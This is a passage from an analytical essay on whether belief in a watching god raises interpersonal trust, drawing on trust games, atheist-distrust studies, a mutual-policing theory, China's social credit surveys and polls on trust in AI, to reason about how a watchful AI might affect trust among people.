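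The results in Israel were more mixed. Trust rose by about 8 percentage points towards partners of the same religion and 5 points towards others. Muslims who thought about God returned about 7 points more, whoever their partner was. Jews who did so returned about 9 points more to other Jews but no more to Muslims, so a Muslim who sent extra money to a Jewish partner because they expected thoughts of God to raise the repayment was, on average, mistaken. Players in Israel also overestimated the overall effect, expecting thoughts of God to raise repayments by 13 points when the actual rise was under 6.

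The increases in repayment are much larger than the effects of faint reminders, but the researchers asked players directly what God would want, and few believers would answer that God wants them to keep the money. On average, American Bs who received $9 returned about $4.20 in the ordinary round and $5.40 after thinking about God. Returning $5.40 leaves B with $3.60 and A, who had kept $2, with $7.40. People who give away that much may be reporting what they think God, or the researchers, would approve of.

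The round with God also always came second, so playing again could explain some of the change. No group thought about what a wise friend or a judge would want, so we don't know whether the change depended on thinking about God in particular.

### Is it the watcher or the person?

People might trust a believer because they think the believer fears a watcher, or because they take belief as a sign of good character. The trust games can partly separate these explanations. Player A knew the partner's religion in both rounds, and the partner hadn't chosen to think about God, so A learned nothing new about the partner's character. The extra trust must have come from something else, most likely an assumption about how thinking about God affects people.

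That assumption could still take two forms. A may have thought that the partner would feel watched, or would remember their moral standards. Pasek and colleagues lean towards the second but say that their results cannot settle the question. A may instead have become more generous on hearing the word "God", but generosity alone would not explain why A also predicted larger repayments.

Research on atheists suggests that people also treat belief in God as a sign of character. *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* (Dayer, Aswamenakul and colleagues, 2024) built on a study in thirteen societies, in which participants were told about a man who tortured animals as a boy and later murdered five homeless people. Some were asked whether he was more likely to be a teacher or a teacher who did not believe in God. Others chose between a teacher and a teacher who did believe. "A teacher"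 is always the correct answer, because it includes both believers and nonbelievers. People who pick the longer description presumably do so because it fits their picture of a murderer. In eleven of the thirteen societies, participants made this mistake more often when the longer description was of an atheist.

Dayer and colleagues repeated the test with 744 Americans and added a "serial helper". As a boy he looks after stray animals, and as a man he takes food and clothes to homeless people and sometimes gives a family his spare room on cold nights. An estimated 60 percent of people wrongly chose the longer answer when it described the helper as a believer, and 4 percent when it described him as an atheist. For the murderer, the estimates were 18 percent for a believer and 64 percent for an atheist. The pattern was similar among 358 people in New Zealand, a fairly secular country. Even people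 with little religious belief showed the bias, though it was stronger among the devout.

Fear of a watcher might explain why people don't expect believers to murder anyone. It explains the spare room less well, because that goes well beyond what most believers think God will check. People seem to credit believers with kindness as well as caution. But Dayer and colleagues cite research in which some people distrusted atheists because they believed supernatural surveillance makes people behave better. These studies measure which descriptions come easily to mind, so someone who pictures a murderer as an atheist might still lend an atheist money.

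Displaying religion doesn't always increase trust, either. Pasek and colleagues mention trust games in Mauritius in which religious markers raised trust within a religion and lowered it between Christians and Hindus. A marker shows which religion someone belongs to, whereas players who knew their partner had been asked to think about God learned only what was on the partner's mind.

If an AI watched everybody, being watched would not mark a person as good the way religious belief does, because it would take no conviction. The AI could raise trust only through what people expected it to do to others. If being watched were optional, though, signing up might become a sign of good character, and people who refused might face some of the suspicion that atheists face now. This prediction is weak because it applies a finding about faith to a choice that might feel more like installing an app.

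### A belief for other people

*Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing* offers a different account of why people want others to fear a god. Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose that people promote moralizing gods in order to control one another. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone benefits when other people cooperate, and nobody can be sure that they will.
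2. People assume that others would cheat less if they feared supernatural punishment.
3. So they endorse the belief that a god punishes cheats, which may also earn them a name for protecting the common good.
4. Their neighbours are doing the same, and each person ends up both promoting the belief and living under it.

The theory requires only that people think the belief improves other people's behavior, whether or not it does. It can therefore accommodate evidence that rival theories have trouble explaining, such as the failed experiments with religious words and the punishing spirits that anthropologists report from small societies. It also explains distrust of atheists without assuming that atheists cheat more. Fitouchi and colleagues also allow for versions in which powerful people use the belief to exploit others.

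The theory is about gods, but the same motives should apply to an AI. People would benefit when the AI restrained others but lose some freedom when it restrained them, so they would probably favour AI oversight of others more than of themselves. Support should be highest among those who think other people are dishonest, and it should fall when supporters realise that the system could be used against them. Support should depend less on whether the AI improves conduct than on whether people believe it does.

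Self-interest alone would predict some of this. Most people also consider themselves honest and may think they do not need a watcher. So evidence for the predictions would be consistent with the theory but would not show that it is correct.

### Social credit in China

China's social credit systems provide a rough test. In 2014 the government published a plan to rate the trustworthiness of citizens, businesses and officials. Local governments then ran pilots, and companies ran commercial programmes such as Sesame Credit, which rewards customers with low-interest loans or deposit-free bicycle hire. The local systems keep "redlists" of people to reward and "blacklists" of people to penalise, for example by restricting train travel. These systems are not much like a watchful AI. According to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford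 research centre, most of them share data between offices, make little use of advanced algorithms and do not watch anyone in real time.

Kostka (2019), in *China’s social credit systems and public opinion*, found surprisingly high approval of these systems in every group surveyed. Of the 2,209 internet users who took part, 80 percent approved, 19 percent were neutral and 1 percent disapproved, according to MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*.

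Much of this fits the policing theory. Good Authority's *What do people in China think about ‘social credit’ monitoring?* (2019) reports that 76 percent of the same respondents saw a general lack of trust in Chinese society as a problem. SCCEI describes a later online survey of 2,028 people in which those with less trust in others supported social credit more, because they thought it could make society more trustworthy.

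People also approved of the systems despite little sign that the systems affected their own behaviour. They reported changing it in only a few areas, such as online shopping and obeying traffic rules. About 43 percent lived in a place with a government pilot, and only about one in nine of those people knew they were part of it. But 72 percent said that a company's social credit rating influenced what they bought, so people were using the systems to check on others while barely noticing that they might be monitored themselves.

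Xu, Kostka and Cao randomly assigned 750 students at elite universities to read different descriptions of social credit. Reading that it could punish someone for criticising the government lowered support by 12 percent, from an average of 7.5 out of 10. Reading that it could punish a drunk driver made no difference, perhaps because students already assumed it could. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* describes a separate study in which Communist Party members and others with ties to the state were less supportive than average. They may resent the extra scrutiny without being powerful enough to escape it.

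The theory fits less well with the finding that wealthy, educated city-dwellers approved most. They may expect other people to be blacklisted, but they also receive most of the perks, so some may approve because they like benefits such as skipping hotel deposits, rather than because they want to police others. None of these surveys tested the prediction directly by asking people to compare monitoring of themselves with monitoring of others.

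### Would they have said so?

People who live under an authoritarian government may not tell a stranger that they dislike its surveillance. Only 1 percent of Kostka's respondents disapproved, which is suspiciously low, since even popular policies usually have more opponents. Kostka points out that half of respondents approved strongly and that interviews gave the same impression. But the interviews don't reassure much, because someone who is careful on an anonymous form is unlikely to be less careful face to face.

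Researchers can use a list experiment to measure views that people may hide when asked directly. They show people several statements and ask only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on any one of them. Half the participants see one extra, sensitive statement. If that half agrees with 2.6 statements on average and the other half with 2.0, about 60 percent must agree with the sensitive one. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that more than 90 percent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50 to 70 percent in list experiments.

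Scholars disagree about how common it is for people to hide their views of the Party, and people may speak more freely about a credit score. If they hid their views on social credit to the same extent, true approval would be between 40 and 60 percent.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the totals, but only if every group hides its views equally. Party members may have felt freer than others to express doubts, which would partly explain their lower reported support. The experiment with students is the strongest result, because reading about the punishment of critics should, if anything, have made them more cautious, and they still reported less support.

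### A chatbot or an official

Two reports describe the same survey finding on trust in AI as an authority differently. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, based on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, ranks AI chatbots above elected representatives, civil servants and faith leaders, and states that 58 percent of people trust chatbots more than their representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58 percent trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 percent trust elected officials to do so. On that reading, 58 percent is the share who trust their chatbot, whether or not they trust it more than officials. When respondents were asked for a direct comparison, 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives.

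Other surveys find much less trust. More than half of 48,000 people in 47 countries were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In the United States, YouGov (2026) found that 47 percent of adults trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23 percent trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

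The wording probably explains much of the gap. "Your chatbot" describes a tool that people have chosen and can ignore. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. Of these, 72 percent had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Roughly half wanted no AI in those decisions at all. Religious belief doesn't reliably overcome this reluctance, since the claim that thinking about God makes people more willing to take an AI's advice failed to replicate.

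These surveys also allow a crude test of the prediction that people would rather see AI used on others than on themselves. AI Directory (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll of Americans (Quinnipiac, 2026), 53 percent supported police use of facial recognition, while 64 percent opposed AI in job performance reviews. These results fit the prediction if people imagine that the police would be looking for criminals but that they themselves would be reviewed.

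In the Rutgers survey, however, 34 percent of people would allow AI to assist with hiring and only 26 percent with parole, so wanting to control others isn't enough to make people welcome an AI judge. If it were, more people should accept AI in parole decisions than in hiring, since far more expect to apply for a job than to come up for parole. Respondents may have feared that software would release someone dangerous, or thought that a person's liberty deserves a human decision.

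As with plate readers, people's politics matter. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI. Across the OECD countries, 43 percent of people were confident it would bring better-tailored services, 35 percent that it would treat people fairly, and 32 percent that it would protect their personal data. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats who were confident AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent between late 2024 and August 2026, while the Republican share rose from 45 to 56 percent. This may be because the presidency changed hands in between.

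Many people would therefore probably be willing to take a watchful AI's advice at first, but few would be willing to accept its judgement. The surveys support this moderately well for Americans and current AI. They are weaker evidence about an AI with a long record of fairness, and trust in chatbots could broaden as people use them for more of their lives. The policing theory also suggests, though only weakly, that people who distrust their neighbours would support the AI most.

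### What a returned wallet reveals

Even if the AI made people behave better, they might end up knowing less about one another. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose 100 people each find a wallet. Sixty would return it regardless, and 40 would return it only if they thought someone would catch them keeping it. If nobody is watching, 60 wallets come back, and every owner who gets one knows that the finder is honest. If everyone fears an all-seeing AI, all 100 wallets come back, and an owner knows only that the finder has a 60 percent chance of being honest, the same as any stranger. If the AI deters half of the 40, then 80 wallets come back and the chance is 75 percent.

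The owners as a group are clearly better off with the AI. But an owner who later has to decide whether to lend the finder money, or whether to believe a promise the AI can't check, has less evidence about whether the finder can be trusted. Honest people also lose something, because returning a wallet no longer shows that they are honest.

The same reasoning ought to apply to gods, yet people trust believers more. One reason may be that believers think their god sees them everywhere. Someone who is honest only because they think God is watching will be honest even in an empty street or a locked room, so their motive hardly matters to anyone who deals with them. For an AI to produce the same trust, it would need to see just as much, and people would need to be sure that nobody could switch it off. If it watched the streets but not homes, people would still be unsure whether others were honest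 at home, where they would have to rely on trust.

People might look for other evidence of character, such as favours that the AI neither demands nor rewards, or they might ask the AI. In the Chinese online survey, 62 percent said they would see a friend with a low social credit score differently or hesitate to think well of them. A score could help strangers decide whom to deal with, but it could also outweigh what someone has learned about a friend over many years.

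A trust game could test the argument. For ten rounds, some pairs would play under an AI that fines any player B who returns less than a third of the money, while other pairs would play unwatched. Everyone would then keep playing with the same partner, without the AI. Players should send more while the AI is there, as they did when their partner was thinking about God. If the argument is right, those who had played under the AI should send less after it is removed than those who never had it, because they would have learned little about their partner from ten fair repayments made under threat of a fine. Both predictions are tentative for a real watchful AI, the second more so because none of the experiments with God tested what happens when the watcher leaves.
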